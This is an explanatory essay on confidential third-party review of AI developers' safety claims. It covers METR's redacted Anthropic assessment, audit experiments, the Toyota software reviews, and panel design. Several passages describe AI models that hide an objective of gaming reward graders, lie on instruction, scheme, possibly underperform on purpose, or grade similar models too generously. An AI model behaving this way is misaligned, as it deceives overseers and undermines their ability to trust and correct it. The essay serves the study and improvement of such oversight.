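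Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to other work.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, for instance about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about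 equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

The published scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The team also based its judgment on evidence that readers cannot see.

The cause of the acceleration was even harder to determine. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster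 may still wait just as long for the training run.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items that METR saw but could not describe:

- key intermediate measures;
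- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods used to train models;
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR found some redactions hard even to describe without giving away what they covered.

It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This greatly strengthens Cotra's case, because a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear number, METR could have reported what it implied, and other experts would have had little to add. Some of METR's own team disagreed with the majority after seeing the evidence.

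METR disclosed other weaknesses in the review. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Outsiders can take these facts into account but cannot check whether they affected METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

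### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this speedup is relative to research done without AI. METR's later figure compares two periods, and Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the first, so the two figures need not match.

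METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

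The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a result 2 percent higher would have crossed the line, and a reader would naturally imagine a wider margin. A reviewer would have needed the private report to correct that impression, but not expertise in AI research, because the task only required comparing two sentences.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold as an early warning of danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

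In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had found the public version moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". For the section on automated research, METR's review supports that presumption about catastrophic risk but is less reassuring about the speed-up.

### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

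The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the options under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person familiar with past dealings said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

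Both proposed controls would make reviews worse. An employee is less likely to volunteer something awkward while a colleague is watching. An evaluator confined to one company could not notice that only one of two developers had run an important test. Confining evaluators this way would also require more qualified evaluators, who are already scarce. Banning the transfer of particular documents or notes between companies would protect secrets with less harm to reviews.

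Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic publicly promised to require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. OpenAI responded in its November terms, which do not let it remove a finding from Apollo's report just for being unfavourable.

Anthropic's promise is hard to reconcile with the redactions in METR's November assessment. These included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts, which do not obviously resemble the examples of the promised categories that Сизов relayed, such as customer data and model architectures, although Anthropic did not present its examples as a complete list. The assessment began in August, two months before the promise, so an older agreement may explain the difference. METR's next report should settle this, because if Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, its categories are not narrow.

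### Which mistakes partial publication can expose

A reviewer can at least state, alongside its published conclusion, whether anything important was redacted. METR wrote in its report on four companies that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers can judge the argument largely on the published evidence. The November assessment came with nearly the opposite statement, so its readers know that the published evidence is not enough to judge the argument.

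A redaction statement can reveal that a reviewer is more confident than the published evidence justifies, but not that they misunderstood the redacted evidence, because the reviewer also judges whether that evidence was important. A reviewer who knows little biology might honestly call an important redacted page unimportant.

The redaction statement may also cover too little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which the company summarised instead of redacting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this material out. METR (2025) had gone further, comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report and finding the redactions justified on balance. A redaction statement should cover evidence the developer left out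 as well as passages it blacked out.

Publishing a short description of every withheld item would reveal more. When someone asked what was missing from METR's public report on GPT-5, Sato of METR said the redactions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI. He said none of them had affected the conclusions.

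This kind of list can expose omissions. If the reviewer of the 400 pages published an index that mentioned troubleshooting scores, a comparison with specialists and test logs, an experienced tester would immediately notice that there were no results for the version without refusal training. The index wouldn't need to include any scores or laboratory steps. It could not show that the reviewer had misread one of the listed items. But it would reveal little confidential information and help others spot missing evidence, which is what an inexperienced reviewer does worst, so it should be the minimum for any confidential review.

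Somebody else has to see the evidence to find a misreading. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

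Anyone with the survey answers could have found the miscounted one, but seeing that the questions were badly framed took experience. Similarly, a second reader of a confidential review will catch slips whatever their background, but will catch errors of judgment only if they know something the first reader did not. Every extra reader also increases the risk of a leak, and METR's two security incidents show that attackers target evaluators too.

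METR's earlier disclosure proposal included sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Parliament is now trying to get METR's November report on such terms. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne gave Anthropic a week on 27 November to hand over the full report or explain the redactions. On 4 December, White refused to provide the report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

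Byrne has the better argument. White objected that the information could help other developers, but she did not explain how a confidential copy would reach them. Still, a committee of politicians probably couldn't judge estimates of algorithmic progress. It could ask specialists from the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read the evidence and say publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Without a public assessment like this, giving the report to a government would help the public little more than the secret US framework for reviewing models does.

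## Is access or skill the tighter limit?

If Anthropic gave Byrne's committee the full METR report, the politicians would have the evidence but probably not the skill to judge it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident knew how to test AI agents but, as Goyal and colleagues point out, could not query the main model involved. An agency with a small budget, or an evaluator with little bargaining power, has to decide whether to work on access or skill first.

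People at Anthropic and METR disagreed about this in 2024, when developers gave outsiders much less access than they do now. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee said they knew of no outside organisation that could perform a full audit, and thought critics were demanding something that did not exist. Someone from METR replied that METR was short of staff and could not promise to test every company's models at short notice. But METR considered companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise, especially for work that took little labour, such as commenting on a company's testing plans or placing one observer inside the company.

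Both answers were convenient, because a developer that blames a shortage of auditors does not have to open its files, and an evaluator that blames closed files does not have to prove its competence. METR's complaint about access now applies less to Anthropic, where six METR staff have access much like an employee's.

Chiodo told Krywko in 2026 that a million documents can be as useless as none, which seems to support the Anthropic employee's view. But Chiodo's remedy was to let auditors talk to staff, which is another kind of access that a company can refuse.

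Both sides could be right about different reviewers. A reviewer finds a flaw only if the evidence they see reveals it and they recognise it. If the evidence reveals the flaw with probability *a*, and the reviewer then recognises it with probability *s*, the chance of finding it is *a* × *s*. An expert with poor access might have *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.8, and so find 16 percent of flaws. Doubling *a* would raise this to 32 percent, while perfect skill would raise it only to 20 percent. The numbers might be reversed for the reviewer of the 400 pages, who has plenty of evidence but knows little biology.

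The formula treats access and skill as separate, but a skilled reviewer also knows what to request. In *Firmware Forensics*, Michael Barr, an engineer who examines software for lawsuits, advises asking for more than the source code. Most competent software teams keep a list of known faults, which may be more useful than the code.

### What access is worth to a simulated auditor

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from access, data and computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. Access ranged from the audited model's final output, to the numerical scores behind it, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. They measured data as the number of queries to the model or recorded conversations with it, and computing power as the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They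 ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

| Task | Models under audit | Amount of data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect a developer that passes off the response to one query as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
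| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the estimate's average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

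In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer replaced the real query with the most similar one that produced the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Faking matching calculations across several layers would be much harder for a developer than changing one answer, which is easy.

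In the lie-detection task, the language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that question right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Here access and data could partly replace each other. A probe with access to one hidden layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 scored by a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations, thirty times as many. With both the layer and the 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98. An auditor may therefore lose little if a developer refuses to reveal its model's deeper layers, provided the developer reveals one hidden layer.

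The trade-off between access and data depended on the model. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. In Mistral's model, the deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator that set its access rules after testing only Gemma would ask for too little access from Mistral. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

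### Lies the auditor had not seen before

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model gave a different answer under pressure from a harmful request than it did in neutral conditions. With the most data, probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing on these lies.

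More data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did too for some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra information fit the probes more closely to the lies they had trained on. On familiar lies, a probe with 100 conversations and no hidden layers scored about 0.73, better than 0.67. Knowing what kind of lie to expect apparently helped more than full access to the model, though the new lies may also have been harder to detect.

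This is the closest the experiment comes to testing an expertise gap, because the auditors were small trained networks, not people. A bigger probe can learn a more complicated pattern, but it cannot detect that a developer has tested the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues also supplied much of the skill by choosing the questions, labelling the examples and, for their main comparisons, keeping the best of the 64 runs. A real auditor has no labelled examples of a danger that nobody has seen. The results therefore show how much access helps an auditor who already knows what to look for, but not whether a novice would gain more from access or from training.

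### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with human auditors. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training, even when users would not want the result. They asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not discover it.

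The result suggests that skilled people need more than the ability to ask questions, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access still had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. This matters because a developer might let reviewers search its training data in a secure room but never let them handle the weights. To compare access with skill, researchers would have to give the same access to teams with different amounts of experience and see which teams found the planted flaws.

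### Two reviews of Toyota's engine software

Outside AI, two groups of experts reviewed the same car software a couple of years apart and reached different conclusions. Drivers had complained that their Toyotas accelerated without warning, and the US road-safety regulator had to decide whether the electronics were to blame. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that campaigns for stricter rules on car electronics, the regulator's defects office had no software engineers during its Toyota investigations. The regulator filled this gap by asking NASA for help.

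NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the team's access to Toyota's designs, engineers and source code as unrestricted. The software specialists worked in Toyota-controlled offices and agreed not to take code or design documents away. They had four scheduled meetings a day with Toyota's engineers and submitted more than 100 formal requests. Toyota's staff in Japan worked on the answers overnight, and the company flew in specialists for a week or two at a time.

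Lawyers suing Toyota hired Barr in 2011, and his team began reviewing the code in January 2012. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes leading seven engineers in a secured room in Maryland and writing a report of more than 800 pages. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, and visitors could not wear belts or watches.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
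| Time with the code | Four months in 2010 | About 18 months from January 2012 |
| Main material | More than 280,000 lines of engine software, chiefly for the 2005 Camry, with design documents and Toyota's engineers on hand | Engine software for several models, the internals of the operating system, and the code of a second chip that monitors the main processor |
| Automatic correction of memory errors | Believed the Camry had it | Found that the 2005 Camry did not |
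| Peak use of the stack, an area of memory for temporary data | 41 percent, from Toyota's analysis | 94 percent |
| Conclusion | Found no software cause, but did not rule one out | Found defects that could open the throttle without reliably triggering a safeguard |

The stack matters because a program that overfills it can overwrite other data. Toyota had calculated the stack's peak use with a tool that could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. NASA noticed that the Camry's software used recursion and that this made the calculation unreliable. Its team partly analysed one of three places where recursion occurred and listed further work on it. Barr found that Toyota had also overlooked about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack.

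In slides for the jury, titled *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr explained how a memory error could become dangerous. The engine software ran 24 tasks at once, and a single wrong bit could stop one of them. One task, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle position and ran many of the safeguards, so its failure could disable both functions. In one test on a car, the throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds after Task X stopped. If the driver was already touching the brake when Task X stopped, a safeguard acted only after the driver's foot came completely off the brake pedal.

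### Why NASA missed what Barr reported

NASA's engineers did not lack skill. They had looked for the kind of malfunction that Barr later described, and they had identified recursion as a danger. They counted 7,134 violations of an industry coding standard to Barr's 81,514, but that comparison makes their work look worse than it was, because they checked only 35 of the rules and Barr checked the full set.

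NASA's team was limited partly by time. It didn't start building a version of the software that it could run as a whole until mid-July, a month before the study ended, and had only intermediate results to report. Deadlines can also limit a team that has enough time for the analysis. OC Weekly reported that a judge in a related federal case refused to consider a software bug newly identified by an expert for the plaintiffs, because the report came four months late.

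NASA's access was also narrower than it thought. Nobody gave it the code for the monitoring chip. A supplier, Denso, had written that code, and Toyota itself did not have it. Safety Research & Strategies report that Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that the car's memory corrected errors. NASA listed error correction among the car's protections.

Two cases cast doubt on Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people. NASA had Toyota's engineers in the building every day and still came away with a wrong figure and a false belief about the memory. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure also proved unreliable. Staff can tell a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer needs time and skill to check any answer the conclusion depends on.

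Barr's team saw more code than NASA, but it also had far more time, could start from NASA's report, and worked for people who wanted to find a defect. All four advantages could have contributed to its extra findings.

The trial also did not establish what had caused the crashes. It concerned a 2007 accident in Oklahoma in which Jean Bookout's Camry sped off a highway ramp, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard" for public safety, according to CNNMoney's *Toyota settles acceleration case after $3 million jury verdict* (2013). Toyota reached a confidential settlement before the jury could consider punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

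Barr told the jury that he could not identify the exact defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He thought an undetected failure of Task X was more likely than not. Bookout's lawyer said that the verdict also rested partly on skid marks up to 150 feet long, which showed she had been braking. Jurors could judge the skid marks without understanding code. Weeks earlier, a California jury had found Toyota not liable for a death in a 2006 Camry, according to the Press Herald.

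The public heard more certainty than either review justified. NASA had written that the absence of proof did not vindicate Toyota's throttle system. But according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." More access or skill would not have prevented this, because LaHood only had to repeat NASA's caveat to be accurate.

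### Matching the remedy to the task

Access is the tighter limit when a reviewer must check whether a developer is telling the truth about something hidden. Cleverness did not help the simulated auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions, and NASA could not review a chip whose code it never received. Skilled evaluators such as METR are often in this position, so METR's 2024 complaint was probably right about its own situation.

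Skill is the tighter limit when the evidence is available but someone has to decide what it means. The reviewer of the 400 pages can read every test question and still not know which ones concern the steps where amateurs fail. Skill also matters more when the danger is unfamiliar, as the probes' failure on new lies suggests. The Anthropic employee's doubt about outside auditors is more convincing for these tasks. METR's November 2026 assessment supports that doubt, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

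A competent statistician with enough queries and computing power may be able to measure something well defined from a model's outputs, such as a fairness gap, without deep access or rare expertise. For the hardest reviews, even more skill and access may not be enough. The centre that read Huawei's code had skilled staff and years of wide access, but its board could still offer only limited assurance.

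Reviewers can tell outsiders whether access or skill limited their review. METR said in 2024 that if its own lack of capacity prevented an agreed test, it would want the public to know that the company was not at fault. Every confidential reviewer should go further and say why each important question went unexamined, whether because the developer refused, time ran out, or nobody on the team knew enough. In the invented review, the reviewers need to ask the developer for the missing results for the version without refusal training, and they need a biologist to sort the troubleshooting questions.

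## Do panels catch what one reviewer misses?

The reviewer of the 400 pages could appoint a panel instead of one biologist. A panel can cover more specialties, so that somebody understands each part of the file. It can also have two people review the same part, so that one notices what the other missed. But experts are scarce, and using them for one purpose leaves fewer for the other. A panel of four with a biologist, a test designer, a statistician and a security engineer has nobody to check the biologist's work.

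### One expert for every role

Krywko reports Chiodo's rule that auditors should match the development team role for role. A simple calculation supports the general idea. Suppose the flaws in a file fall equally into four fields, one of them biology, and a specialist catches 60 percent of the flaws in their own field and 5 percent of the rest. If they work independently, four specialists from different fields will catch 66 percent of all the flaws, while four biologists will catch 38 percent. Eight specialists, two from each field, will catch 88 percent.

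The rule is less useful for choosing the panel's members. Many roles at a developer, such as negotiating for data centres, have little to do with whether a model is below a danger threshold. A team that mirrors the developer's will also share its gaps. If the developer has nobody who has taught amateurs laboratory work, neither will the panel, even though the safety claim depends on where amateurs fail. It would be better to list everything the claim depends on and find someone who can judge each item, much as the Google judgment named the fields its technical committee had to cover.

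### Five people reading the same pages

If each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of noticing a given flaw, and five reviewers read the same pages independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent.

Now suppose that all the reviewers share a blind spot that makes them miss the same 30 percent of flaws. Each reviewer still finds 40 percent of all flaws, and so must find 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57 percent, of those outside the blind spot. The share of flaws the panel finds falls to 0.7 × (1 − (1 − 0.4/0.7)⁵), or 69 percent.

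Adding similar reviewers could never raise this panel's detection rate above 70 percent. A sixth member with the same training would add less than one percentage point, while one who also finds 40 percent of flaws but has no blind spot would raise the rate to 81 percent. The panel gains far more from someone who thinks differently than from another similar reviewer, even if neither is better than the existing members.

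Software inspections show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that inspections catch 57 percent of defects on average. It also describes an experiment in which two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two. Shared blind spots could explain this, although people may also read less carefully when they know three others are reading.

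### Estimating what everyone missed

Reviewers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws they all missed. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12 flaws, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws. If those 10 flaws are half of the total, the file contains 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the two reviewers found 16, so about four remain.

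This estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. If neither can see 30 percent of the flaws, the estimated 20 are only the other 70 percent, so the true total is about 29 and the reviewers have missed 13 flaws instead of four. The estimate is also too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

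Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the formula on documents with known defects. NASA software professionals read specifications, including a 17-page cash machine specification containing 29 defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being harder to find, were typically off by 5 to 16 percent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise concluded that the formula gives low estimates because software work does not fully meet its assumptions.

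A panel should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep reading, but the panel should not stop just because the estimate is low. A confidential panel could also publish the figures, since saying that two reviewers listed 12 and 10 items, with six in common, reveals nothing about biology. The overlap is meaningful only if each reviewer submits a list before talking to the others.

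### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. This works best if different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students used the same specification but were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a program they had already tested heavily.

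The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. A reviewer with the same misconception could have approved the faulty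 code.

Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one person but leave those that many people make. If so, a careful developer's file is particularly hard for a panel to review, because the developer's own scientists have already removed the flaws they could see, and any that remain may be ones that people with their training tend to miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the work, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot simply assume separately written programs fail independently.

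### AI models on the panel

A panel that is short of people could add AI models running offline in the secure room, but models seem to share even more mistakes with each other than people do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

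Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of effective votes is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the majority, but the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task that did have definite correct answers. By a rough estimate, panels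 of people were worth about twice as many votes.

The difference is larger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two answers was better. On RewardBench, a general set of such questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers then compared panels on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set on safety.

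| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All six and five weaker open-weight models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The weaker models added independent evidence because they made different mistakes. They also seem to have improved the majority's answers on the harder safety questions, although a difference of three or four points on 300 questions could be luck. On the general questions, the three strongest models did slightly better alone.

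AI reviewers may also be too generous to other AI models. Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to give too much credit when grading a less accurate model, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. A panel should therefore not use one of the developer's own models to grade the answers in the troubleshooting test.

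### Dividing a secret file

If the developer splits the 400 pages into compartments, the biologist could review the questions and answers, the test designer the instructions and logs, the statistician the scores and grading code, and the security engineer the filters that block dangerous requests.

Some flaws will then go unnoticed because they involve more than one part. Suppose the engineer confirms that the filter blocks every question that names a dangerous organism. The biologist knows that amateurs mostly fail at ordinary laboratory technique, which they could ask about without naming any organism. Neither specialist sees anything wrong in their own part, and they would have to share what they know to realise that the filter misses the most useful kind of help. Knight and Leveson likewise note that many faults in large programs occur in the connections between components.

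Each specialist should therefore list the assumptions about the other parts that their conclusion depends on. The engineer might write that the filter is adequate if dangerous questions always name an organism. Someone then has to send this assumption to the biologist, who would reject it. The original reviewer can coordinate this without knowing any biology, because it only requires checking that someone competent has examined every assumption. If nobody on the panel can examine one, the panel should state that in its final report.

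Specialists will not list assumptions they don't know they are making, so each pair of specialists should also meet to compare their parts of the file. Four parts make six pairs, which is manageable, but ten would make 45. The developer should therefore not divide the file too finely, and should let at least one experienced panel member read all of it.

### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

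Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

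*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then divided the detailed work. For example, two members each took one branch of the argument and criticised the other's findings. The team developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

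The reviewers found important gaps in the safety case, which did not define severe harm or say whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' best counterexample was a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody was hiding anything. They also cited a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, but that example is weaker because the firm lost about $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

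The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out the possibility that the model had underperformed on purpose.

The panel had to work from published documents, a limit that more reviewers would not have removed. It did not see any list of hazards, estimate of the remaining risk, or description of the complete system and the people overseeing it, and it could not tell whether DeepMind had such documents. It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was not otherwise involved.

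The six lists of doubts from the separate first readings already contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted problems more readily. But when the team returned to the lists at the end, it found several significant doubts that nobody had pursued. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A panel can avoid losing such points by assigning every early doubt to a member, who must answer it or report that it remains open.

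The panel should also send its first doubts to the developer quickly. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case and asked for the missing documents before doing more work. Their review took about four person-months and appeared almost a year after the safety case. The review shows that a panel can find serious problems, but not how much better six people did than one would have, because nobody knows how many flaws the safety case contained.

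### Majority votes, consensus and dissent

A panel needs a rule for combining its members' opinions. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 is a mathematical argument for majority voting. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right.

When each reviewer is more likely to miss a subtle flaw than notice it, the theorem implies that a majority vote will catch it less often than one reviewer working alone. If five reviewers each notice the flaw 40 percent of the time and vote without talking, a majority will recognise it only 32 percent of the time. If all five have to agree, they will recognise it 1 percent of the time. A panel that follows up every concern raised by even one member will catch the flaw 92 percent of the time.

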